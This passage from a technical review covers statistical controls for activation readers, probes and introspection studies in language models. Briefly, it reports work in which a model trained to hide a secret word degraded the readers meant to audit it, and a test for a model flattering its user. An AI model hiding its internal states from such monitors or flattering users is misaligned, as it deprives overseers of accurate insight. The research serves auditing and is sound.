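The researcher also has not shown that the reader ignores the state. The remaining 10 answers are 5% of the items, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 12 percentage points. If the true difference is 5 points and the discordant pairs keep the same proportions, the researcher would need about 780 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

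A large study could still find no difference for reasons unrelated to the target model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) describe readers that became worse at naming a hidden word after training on activations from a model that hid it. In one setting, a standard reader named the word 94% of the time and the specially trained readers named it 35% of the time, although probes could still find the word inside those readers. A positive control would reveal this kind of failure by testing the reader on vectors from which a working reader should recover the state.

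### When the control still contains the state

A same-text control can also make a good reader look bad if the control vector still carries some of the information it should lack. If a target model first concluded that a user was Irish and then received a correction, its later activations may still encode "Irish". Some of the 114 correct answers with the control vector could then come from reading that leftover information, and the 5-point contrast would understate how much the reader learns from activations.

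Koyun measured a leak of this kind. When every treatment field was withheld, a language model could still name the drug class 45% of the time, against 2% by chance, because it could infer the class from the disease and the eligibility rules. The difference between the full and blind versions is therefore a lower bound on how much knowing the treatment contributes.

Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on published benchmark questions, which raised accuracy on those questions by 25 points. Accuracy also rose by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Because most of the gain carried over to the paraphrases, comparing them with the original questions would detect only about 6 points. They estimate that this comparison misses 76% of the effect (interval 50% to 113%).

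*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) similarly argues that an apparent effect may be real even though a placebo reproduced it. The placebo rules falsely labeled some scientists as language model users, but they tended to select prolific scientists, as the real detector did, and real users were over-represented in the placebo group by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5. With activation readers, a researcher can check for the same problem by training a probe to find the original state in the control vectors.

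### The permutation test and thresholds fixed in advance

McNemar's test requires answers that are simply right or wrong. A permutation test also works with graded scores, such as the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. For each item, the researcher has one score with the real vector and one with the control. If the choice of vector makes no difference, the labels "real" and "control" are interchangeable. The researcher therefore swaps the two labels on a random selection of items, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this $B$ times. The p-value is

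$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled differences} \geq \text{observed difference}\}}{B + 1}$$

For the same-text comparison in the example, this amounts to finding the probability of at least 30 heads in 50 coin tosses, which is about 10%. The earlier figure of 16% also counted differences in the opposite direction and used an approximation. Items that share a text should have their labels swapped together, because their scores are not independent.

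The choice of score can change the result. Bauer and colleagues found that some readers answer "No" to most yes-or-no questions. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, one reader's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. But the reader tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was the correct answer, so its AUROC was 0.83. A researcher who computed both scores could argue either that the reader works or that it fails by reporting only one of them.

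Researchers can also choose the layer, the token positions and the wording of the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, it found regions that appeared to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends also running an interpretability method on a network with random weights to check whether it still returns a finding.

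Researchers can limit this freedom by fixing the hypotheses and thresholds before they see the results. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) did this to test whether feedback helps small models repair code. Its placebo feedback had the same number of bullet points as the real feedback. The study had two main hypotheses, and the overall verdict was negative unless both passed their thresholds.

Researchers usually count a placebo test as passed if they find no significant difference, which makes a small, noisy study more likely to pass. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, propose assuming that there is a difference and requiring evidence that it is negligible. If the researcher in the worked example had decided beforehand to ignore differences below 5 points, the result would not settle the question, because the interval of −2 to 12 includes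 zero but also extends well beyond 5.

### Testing the state against what the text suggests

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a test that needs no substitute vector. It checks whether an algorithm predicts its intended target better than it predicts an "impermissible proxy", a quantity it should not predict. For example, a law school admissions algorithm should predict success in the program, not an applicant's race.

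The procedure first calibrates the algorithm's scores separately for each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not distort the comparison. It then calculates the prediction error for each person and outcome. If there is only one acceptable outcome, it applies a one-sided paired test. If there are several, it ranks the errors within each person and uses a permutation test. The null hypothesis is that the algorithm predicts the proxy at least as well as an acceptable outcome, so the algorithm passes only if there is strong evidence against this. Failing the test is inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small.

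Coston tried this on models that predict first-year law school grades. The standard model passed for gender but not for race. Another model, whose training was meant to remove information about race, did not pass either, even though its correlation with race (0.10) was lower than its correlations with grades and bar exam results (0.14 to 0.21). Coston also applied Holm's correction for multiple tests, which compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

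For an activation reader, the intended target is the target model's state, and the impermissible proxy is the answer that the text alone suggests. A researcher could obtain the proxy by giving the text to a separate model. The test needs items where the state and the proxy differ, such as a message that points to Ireland when the target model has concluded that the user is Scottish. Passing the test would show that the reader's answers follow the state more closely than the text. It would not show that the reader ignores the text, and an auditor would still need to know how often the reader errs.

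### How much a correct answer is worth

A p-value does not tell an auditor how far to trust a single answer. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use the likelihood ratio for this purpose. Let $T$ mean that a claim is true and $C$ that the result looks convincing. The ratio is

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \text{not } T)}$$

and observing the result multiplies the odds of the claim by $\Lambda$. If a convincing result is almost as common when the claim is false, $\Lambda$ is close to 1 and the result is hardly evidence at all.

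The main example is software that reconstructs what a person is seeing from brain activity. It can generate realistic pictures even when it has extracted little from the brain. If genuine reconstructions look realistic 95% of the time and spurious ones 90%, the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ is about 1.06. A harder test is to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates by its resemblance to the reconstruction. If genuine reconstructions pass this test 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, $\Lambda$ is 90.

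In the worked example, the reader was right 62% of the time with the real vector and 41% with no vector, so a correct answer favors the real vector by a factor of 1.5. Against the same-text control, the factor is 62/57, or about 1.09, which would raise an auditor's probability that the state was present from 50% to 52%. Further correct answers may add less, because answers that depend on the same shortcut are not independent evidence. Because the factor depends on the control, Kamitani and Shirakawa ask researchers to report which "false" case they measured along with the number.

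They also insist that the control go through every step of the analysis, including any selection of results. Suppose a convincing result appears 90% of the time when a claim is true and 2% of the time when it is false, a ratio of 45. If a researcher runs 20 independent analyses and reports the best, the chance of at least one convincing result when the claim is false rises to $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, and the ratio falls to about 2.7. An auditor who asks a reader 20 questions and reports the most alarming answer should therefore ask it the same 20 questions with control vectors and pick the most alarming answer there too.

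## Control tasks for probes: random labels for part-of-speech tags

By 2019, researchers had trained probes that predicted parts of speech, syntax and other properties from language models' activations, often with high accuracy. Many took this as evidence that the models had learned grammar. But a probe also learns from its own training data, which may contain tens of thousands of labeled sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if activations preserve the input text, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

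Some researchers had already compared probes on a trained model with probes on a network with random weights. Belinkov (2021) recounts in *Probing Classifiers* that probes could decode a good deal of information even from the random networks. Hewitt and Liang kept the trained model's activations and randomized the labels instead.

### Giving each word a random tag

The real tags in "Dogs bark loudly" are noun, verb and adverb. The researcher builds a control task by drawing a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and using it wherever that word occurs.

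| Word | Real tag in this sentence | Control tag in every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | noun | preposition |
| bark | verb | adjective |
| loudly | adverb | noun |

In "The bark peeled off", the real tag of "bark" changes to noun, but its control tag is still adjective.

Hewitt and Liang used a set of 45 tags and randomly assigned one to each word, drawing each tag about as often as it occurs in real text. They then trained a new probe of the same design on the same activations, with the control tags as labels, and tested it on other sentences. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to detect which word an activation came from and memorize that word's tag. It can succeed on new sentences because words recur with the same tag. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences.

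They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe scores well on both tasks, memorization could also explain its accuracy on the real one.

### Accurate probes with low selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks. They used MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and also tried MLPs with only 10 units per hidden layer.

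| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large MLPs learned arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones. Their 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe may therefore come from their greater capacity to memorize. Shrinking the hidden layers lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on real tags but by about 12 points on arbitrary ones. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, did not help; it lowered the two-layer MLP's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

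ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, only slightly above the 96.3% it reached on an untrained network. Selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4 points, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. The first layer's higher accuracy could mean that it encodes parts of speech better, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use a word's identity as a shortcut to its part of speech, and that this identity is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the input. A probe on the second layer would then have to rely more on what the model had computed from context.

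Low selectivity doesn't show that a property is missing from the activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked two models through their training and found negative selectivity at every checkpoint for two properties of sentence structure, a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The control task was easier than the real one because it requires only the word's identity, which is easy to read from the residual stream, while both properties depend heavily on context. Selectivity still rose steadily for both properties, so the models may have been learning them throughout training.

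### Disputes over what the control measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that extracts information and one that learns the task. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information $I(T; R)$, the amount that an activation $R$ reveals about a tag $T$. Because a less accurate probe only underestimates this amount, they argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. They also object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table of the training labels, so choosing probes for selectivity favors those that memorize badly, even though memorization is part of knowing a language.

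They proposed changing the activation instead of the labels. A control function $c$ replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, and the gain is

$$G = I(T; R) - I(T; c(R))$$

In tests of a multilingual version of the language model BERT in eleven languages, its activations gave more information about parts of speech than word-only vectors in just five. The gain was always below 9% of the total uncertainty about the tag. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the word alone leaves little uncertainty about the tag.

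Pimentel and colleagues also proved that activations cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. Researchers with a perfect probe would therefore learn about the language but nothing about the model. Auditors face the same problem with text inversion.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. They showed that, if researchers measure both by the probe's prediction loss, the errors of the two methods differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe. They also compared the methods across more than 10,000 probe settings and reported strong agreement. The rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16, though accuracy and loss correlated about as weakly within each method. Their proof also assumes that the random labels are independent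 of the activations. This is doubtful once each word has its random tag, because the activation encodes the word and the word determines the tag.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) challenged this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* with an experiment that used the language model GPT-2 as its own probe. They left its weights unchanged and trained only a prefix, a series of 200 vectors placed before the text, to make the model output a given word's tag. They compared this prompt-based probe with conventional probes, both on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

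| Probe | Real tags, trained model | Control tags, trained model | Real tags, random weights | Control tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

On the trained model, the prompt-based probe had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. This suggests that the prompt-based probe learns the most by itself. Results on the random-weight model suggest the opposite, because the prompt-based probe barely beat the 12.58% accuracy of always choosing the most common tag, while the MLP reached 47.89%.

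To explain the conflict, Li, Cotterell and Sachan questioned the idea that activations cannot help with random labels. If control accuracy came from the probe alone, it should be about the same whichever activations the probe reads. But the prompt-based probe's control accuracy fell from 74.48% on the trained model to 7.66% on the random-weight model, and the other two probes also did much worse on the random-weight model. The trained model's activations must therefore help with the control task, probably by making each word easier to identify.

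Randomizing the model's weights disrupts the probe as well as the activations it reads, because a prefix works through the model's layers. The 7.66% may therefore understate how much a prefix can memorize in a working model. Li, Cotterell and Sachan acknowledge that the prefix has trained parameters and apparently learned at least the most common tag. They leave open why the probe does so badly on the random model and so well on the trained one.

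No direct reply seems to have appeared. Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe itself can learn a control task, but also that the probe must first identify the word from its activation. Their comparison of ELMo's layers depends on the second point. The two statements are consistent if the activation identifies the word and the probe learns which tag goes with it. Control accuracy then depends on both how well the probe learns the tags and how easily it can identify the words, and either may cause a difference in selectivity between two models.

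*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) estimates how many bits it would take to send someone the labels if they already had the activations. This measure penalizes a probe for both its errors and its complexity, and it doesn't need a subtraction.

### Position controls in 2026

Control tasks are still used. Barez and colleagues include them in their recommended standards for probing research, and *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes six false positives that they prevented. In six models, MLP probes ranked an object's correct color among their top ten outputs at least 82% of the time. In one model, top-ten accuracy was 82.4% with real labels and 88.2% with control labels. There were only about eight colors, so a probe could do well by learning which labels were common.

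*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that the concern behind control tasks doesn't apply to its probes, which predict how often a certain letter occurs in a word. A token's identity does not reveal its spelling, so the probe would have to decode character information. This argument is convincing for words outside the probe's training data, but a probe could memorize the count for a word it was trained on, just as it memorizes a random tag.

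Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them elsewhere. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to a different shortcut, a token's position in a chain of reasoning. They had two models reason step by step through questions from 25 tasks, and saved the activation at each token. They then told each model to answer the same question immediately, and replaced the last activation of that prompt with a saved one. They labeled the saved activation "recovering" if the answer was now correct and "failed" if it was not, and trained a linear probe to predict these labels.

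Activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained control probes on two sets of altered labels:

- The **origin control** gives all activations at the same position one random label. A probe can learn these labels only by detecting where in the chain an activation came from.
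- The **within-position control** shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. If 30 of 100 activations at the tenth token were recovering, 30 of them still have that label, but which ones is random. A probe can learn only the success rate of each position.

Selectivity here is a difference in AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages over the 25 tasks.

| Measure | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
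|---|---|---|
| AUROC with real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC with origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| AUROC with within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

Success rates by position raised a probe's score only slightly above chance, so they explain little of its performance on the real labels. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 pairs of model and task. The smallest value was 0.042, for Qwen on questions about causal judgment, where the probe scored only 0.524 on the real labels.

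The within-position shuffle also breaks the link between labels and questions. Some questions may be easier to recover than others at every position, and a probe that detected those questions would also beat this control. The result is therefore evidence against position as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the probe detects anything specific to a single reasoning step.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) controls for position in a similar way, by giving each sequence's whole series of labels to another sequence. On a parity task, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

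### Changing the labels or changing the input

A control task resembles a negative control outcome. Grammar cannot affect a randomly drawn tag, but memorization can raise a probe's score on both random and real tags. Unlike a placebo question, a control task requires training a second probe. The second probe's score indicates how much a probe of that design can learn from those activations, but the original probe may have worked differently.

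A negative control exposure keeps the trained probe and changes its input. For example, a researcher could replace the activation of "bark" in "Dogs bark loudly" with its activation in "The bark peeled off". If the probe still outputs "verb", its answer probably depends on the word and not the context. A control task measures the probe's capacity, so it cannot show what a particular answer depended on.

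Some studies now use both kinds of control. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels to check whether they have any real association with the activations. It also replaces the activations with statistics about short character sequences in the text, to measure how well the wording alone predicts the labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has trained on a benchmark, requires one control with random labels and another that uses the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of items.

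### Why random labels say little about a verbalizer

A linear probe gets all its information about parts of speech from its training labels, so replacing them with random ones is informative. A verbalizer, however, already has information about subjects such as hurling and Ireland. The reader built by Karvonen and colleagues can also answer a new question without being retrained, so there is no training step in which to substitute random labels.

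If the auditor instead marked the reader's existing answers against random labels, the result would not show how the reader got those answers. Suppose the reader outputs "Irish" for the letter about hurling and Cork, and the random label is "Brazilian". The answer would be marked wrong whether the reader decoded the target model's inference, recovered the word "hurling" or followed a hint in the question, so accuracy would fall to chance in all three cases.

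Retraining the reader on random nationalities would measure how many arbitrary answers it can memorize. That would reveal little about how it produced "Irish" before, so it would not solve the problem. Barez and colleagues warn that a verbalizer trained on too little or too uniform data may memorize superficial links between activations and explanations. Training on random answers would show how easily it can do so, which might still help a developer.

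Random tags meet the shared-bias condition for a probe, which can memorize arbitrary tags, but random nationalities do not meet it for a verbalizer, whose prior favors "Irish" for someone who follows hurling. Exposing that prior requires cases where the target model has learned something that contradicts it. In their study of privileged information, Li and colleagues used verbalizers to read the activations of a model trained on shuffled facts about people. The verbalizers scored higher against the original facts than against the shuffled ones the model had learned.

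## Absent vectors, random vectors and empty features as baselines

Researchers have measured an activation oracle's prior by asking it questions without giving it a vector. This control is especially informative when a language model answers questions about its own activations. The researcher injects a known vector on some trials and nothing on others, and so always knows the correct answer.

### Asking a model whether it detects an injected concept

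Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey then asked each model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey saved the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. On injection trials, Lindsey added this vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. The control trials used no vector.

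Text inversion cannot explain a correct answer here, because the prompt is the same in both conditions and never mentions bread. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injection and named the right concept. The model also had to report the injection before or while naming the concept. Otherwise it could have written "bread" for no reason and inferred from its own output that something was wrong.

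Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, still far below 20%. The 20% may be slightly too high, because Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength and reported the best combination.

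Without control trials, some much weaker results would look just as good. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran the test on several versions of the open model Gemma 3 27B, including a base version trained only to predict text and an assistant version trained further to answer users. "Strength" is the number by which the injected vector is multiplied.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
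|---|---|---|
| Base, strengths up to 4 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Assistant, strength 4 | about 39% | 0% |
| Assistant, strength 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant without refusals, strength 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |

When there is an injection, the base model and the assistant report it at almost the same rate. But the base model reports an injection just as often when there is none, so its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is not evidence of one.

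For the last row, Macar and colleagues removed a direction in activation space that controls refusals, because they suspected that assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts. Removing it raised both detection and false alarms, so the assistant's lack of false alarms on control trials is partly due to a default "no" that also suppresses correct reports.

### Random vectors as a second baseline

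Control trials without an injection cannot show whether any disturbance would make the model report an injection. Lindsey therefore also injected random vectors. These had no effect until their length matched that of a concept vector at strength 8, whereas concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4. Even at that length, random vectors led Opus 4.1 to report an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

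A random vector is a real injection, so these nine reports were correct. Random vectors are a negative control only for the further claim that the model can identify the injected concept, because they have no known concept to identify. The model still named concepts when given random vectors or reversed concept vectors, including "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", and Lindsey suspects that it made them up.

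Training can change what a random-vector control measures. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to detect injected concepts. The best model detected 95.5% of concepts absent from its training data, and none of the seven raised false alarms on trials without an injection. Gemma 2 9B, another of the models, correctly ignored 94% of random vectors as long as the concept vectors. However, one-eighth of the training examples contained random vectors of this kind, so the 94% partly measures how well the model had learned to ignore them.

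Rivera and Africa then made concept vectors by other methods and rescaled them to the same length. Gemma 2 9B detected 64% to 96% of the vectors whose cosine similarity to its training vectors was about 0.7 or more (1 means the same direction), but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. The model had therefore learned to recognize directions similar to those in its training, and its failure to report a random vector is little evidence of whether it would report a meaningful but unfamiliar one.

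### Placebo questions and the tendency to answer yes

An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. To check this, Lindsey repeated the injections with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The rate of "yes" answers did not rise.

The same control gave the opposite result in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) measured how much an injection raised the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", for a question about an injected thought and for a factual question like Lindsey's. The two increases were about equal at all 40 combinations of layer and strength, so a general shift toward "Yes" accounted for the whole apparent effect. One remedy is to use a task without yes-or-no answers. Macar and colleagues report that Godet, who had found a similar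 shift toward "Yes" in another model, still measured above-chance detection on such a task.

Lindsey's placebo questions may also have been too easy. A push toward "yes" that cannot change a confident answer about breathing underwater might still change an uncertain one about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts and made their placebo questions resemble the real one more closely. Each kept the story about a researcher who manipulates a model, but asked about something else:

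- whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model
- whether the researcher had given the model the feeling of having hands
- whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow

At many layers, the models reported an injection into the other model as often as an injection into themselves. Unrelated factual questions had shown little sign of this tendency to agree. The results were better at layer 30, where Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies, averaged over strengths. At the highest strength, it also reported feeling hands 29% of the time and agreed about the cow 16.3% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the effect is real at such layers because every placebo rate there was lower than the rate for the real question. Part of the 53.9% could still come from the tendency to agree.

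The experiment included few control trials without an injection. There were no false alarms in 30 such trials for Qwen or 50 for Llama, but with only 30 trials, Qwen's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 12%. This uncertainty casts doubt on the 3.6% detection rate at Qwen's weakest layer, but not on the result at layer 30.

Macar and colleagues used opposite vectors, rather than placebo questions, to test for a tendency to say "yes". If some concept vectors merely pointed in a direction that promotes "yes", their opposites should promote "no". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, Gemma reported an injection for both directions, which a single "yes" direction cannot explain.

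### Reporting an injection without identifying it

Even when a model does detect an injected vector, it may not identify the concept the vector represents. In 4,733 cases, Qwen reported an injection but named a specific wrong concept, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald argue that wrong guesses would be related to the injected concept if the models had partly identified it, but the guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the vector.

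A model can also name the injected concept correctly without reading the vector. Injecting a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write about bread in any context. In Lindsey's placebo trials, which asked unrelated questions, the concept turned up more often as the injection strength increased. Lederman and Mahowald separated this effect from reading the vector by stopping the injection just before Qwen began to reply. Detection barely changed, but with injections at later layers, Qwen named the right concept much less often. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones. With injections at layer 35, they appeared after about 43 words on average, compared with about 12 for wrong guesses.

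The same could happen in an activation reader. A vector that carries the word "Cork" might make words related to Ireland more likely in the reader's answer to any question. An auditor could check for this by asking about something unrelated, such as the target model's opinion of a recipe, and counting how often Ireland comes up.

### Disruption in the Pythia experiment

In the introspection trials, a model that detects a disruption has answered the question correctly. Disruption is harder to interpret when researchers measure accuracy on another task. Zhang and Xin tried to pass a step of reasoning from one language model, Pythia-160M, to another, Pythia-410M. They trained a linear translator to predict the receiver's activations from the sender's, and its output had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real activations. They injected translated vectors at layer 16 of the receiver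 while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions.

The table gives the number of correct answers. Where a condition had a random element, the number is the average of three runs, rounded. The last column gives the purpose of each comparison.

| Vector at layer 16 | Correct answers | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 35 | The receiver's normal performance |
| Receiver's own activations, put back unchanged | 35 | Harm from the injection procedure itself |
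| Zeros | 1 | The loss of the receiver's own activations |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0 | The effect of any vector of that length |
| Translated vectors, original length | 1 | The proposed method |
| Translated vectors, rescaled to the usual length | 3 | The method without the error in length |
| Translated vectors from another question | 2 | Whatever is not specific to the question |
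| Translated vectors, partly replacing the original | 19 | The method at a lower dose |
| Translated vectors, added at a very low strength | 37 | The method with the original left almost intact |

Putting the receiver's own activations back left its accuracy unchanged at 0.0884, but because the activations were identical, this tests little more than whether the code works. It does not show how well the receiver performs when given a vector that differs from its own. Inserting the receiver's activations from a paraphrase of the question would have tested that.

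Zhang and Xin take the zero score for random vectors to rule out the idea that any vector of the right length would be enough. But no injected vector clearly improved accuracy, so there was no improvement for that idea to explain. The result for zeros also suggests that random vectors would have scored close to zero because they replaced the original activations, even if their content had done no harm.

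Translated vectors failed almost as completely. Their average length was 0.85, compared with about 69 for the receiver's own activations, but correcting the length raised the score only from one correct answer to three. With so few correct answers, the experiment cannot show whether the receiver is unable to read the vectors or could read them if the injection did not disrupt it.

The scoring method may have exaggerated the collapse, because it counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in it. Zhang and Xin audited 65 answers that contained the expected string but did not match it exactly. In 29 of them, the right word appeared only in passing. Some of the 35 correct answers may therefore have counted only because the receiver happened to repeat a word from the prompt, and a disrupted model that writes nonsense would lose these too.

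The very low strength avoids most of the disruption. Its gain over no injection was 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −0.4 to 1.3, so this result provides no evidence that the receiver used the translated vectors. If the gain had been clear, the right baseline would have been a random vector added at the same strength, which Zhang and Xin did not test.

A different measure can distinguish the content of a vector from the damage it does. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) also fitted linear maps between Pythia models, including one from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 12 of Pythia-410M. The paper changed the first model's activation at one token position, translated the change, and added it to the second model's activation instead of overwriting that activation. It then measured the correlation between the resulting shifts in the two models' next-token predictions.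 The median correlation was 0.80, and it fell to about zero when the paper randomly rotated the translated change, which preserves its length.

Both the real and the rotated changes disturb the second model, but only the real changes do so in the way expected from the first model's behavior. Information can therefore pass between these models through a linear map. Zhang and Xin may have missed this because they overwrote activations, although matching shifts in predictions is a much easier test than solving a reasoning problem.

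### Empty descriptions and three acceptance rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* is mainly about the broader problem that a test may accept a description containing no information. Its first example comes from physics, where researchers often simplify a complicated system by tracking only a few quantities and accept the simplification if those quantities predict their own future. A simplification that turns every state into zero passes this test perfectly, because zero is always followed by zero. It passed for 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

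The study measures such failures with three rates. Let $G = 1$ mean that a candidate passes the acceptance test, and $H = 1$ that it passes a separate test of something that should follow if the claim about it is true. Then

$$\mathrm{NAR} = \Pr(G = 1 \mid \text{null}), \qquad \mathrm{PAR} = \Pr(G = 1 \mid \text{genuine}), \qquad \mathrm{CAR} = \Pr(H = 1 \mid G = 1,\ \text{not null})$$

- The **null acceptance rate** (NAR) is the share of deliberately empty candidates that the test accepts. For an activation reader, it could be how often the reader reports a hidden goal when it receives a random vector.
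- The **positive acceptance rate** (PAR) is the share of known genuine candidates that it accepts. A test that rejected everything would have a perfect NAR but a PAR of zero.
- The **consequence agreement rate** (CAR) is the share of accepted candidates that the second test supports.

On a set of artificial systems with known answers, the original test accepted 47 of 72 empty simplifications, an NAR of 0.65. The researchers then required simplifications to preserve certain measurable quantities. This lowered the NAR to zero, and the test still accepted all 24 genuine simplifications, a PAR of 1.

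### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

The study applied the same rates to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ are the vectors on the list, $b$ is a constant vector, and nearly all of the weights $z_i$ are zero for any one activation. Each entry on the list is a feature, which fires when its weight is above zero. In this study, the autoencoders for Pythia-160M had 6,144 features, of which 32 fired at a time.

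Features have no names, so researchers label them according to the text on which they fire. An autoencoder with labels is a kind of activation reader, since a firing feature with the label "London" amounts to a claim that the model is representing London. Here the label was the next token $C$ that was most over-represented when the feature fired:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\Pr(\text{next token is } C \mid \text{feature fires})}{\Pr(\text{next token is } C)}$$

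If "London" is the next token 0.1% of the time overall but 2% of the time when a feature fires, the enrichment is 20. The test accepted any label with an enrichment above 4.

The researchers tried the test on four empty features at each of two layers in Pythia-160M and two in Pythia-410M. The empty features were a random direction, a real feature's vector with its entries shuffled, a real feature's vector with noise added, and a feature that almost never fired. The test rejected all 16, so the NAR was zero.

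These empty features were easy to reject. None had an enrichment above 1.2, while the real features used to make the noisy copies had enrichments of 137 to 187. The study says that this set of nulls "tests little". The first three kinds counted as firing wherever an activation pointed even slightly in their direction, which probably happened on a large share of tokens. A real feature fires far more selectively. A stricter null would fire as rarely as a real feature but on unrelated tokens.

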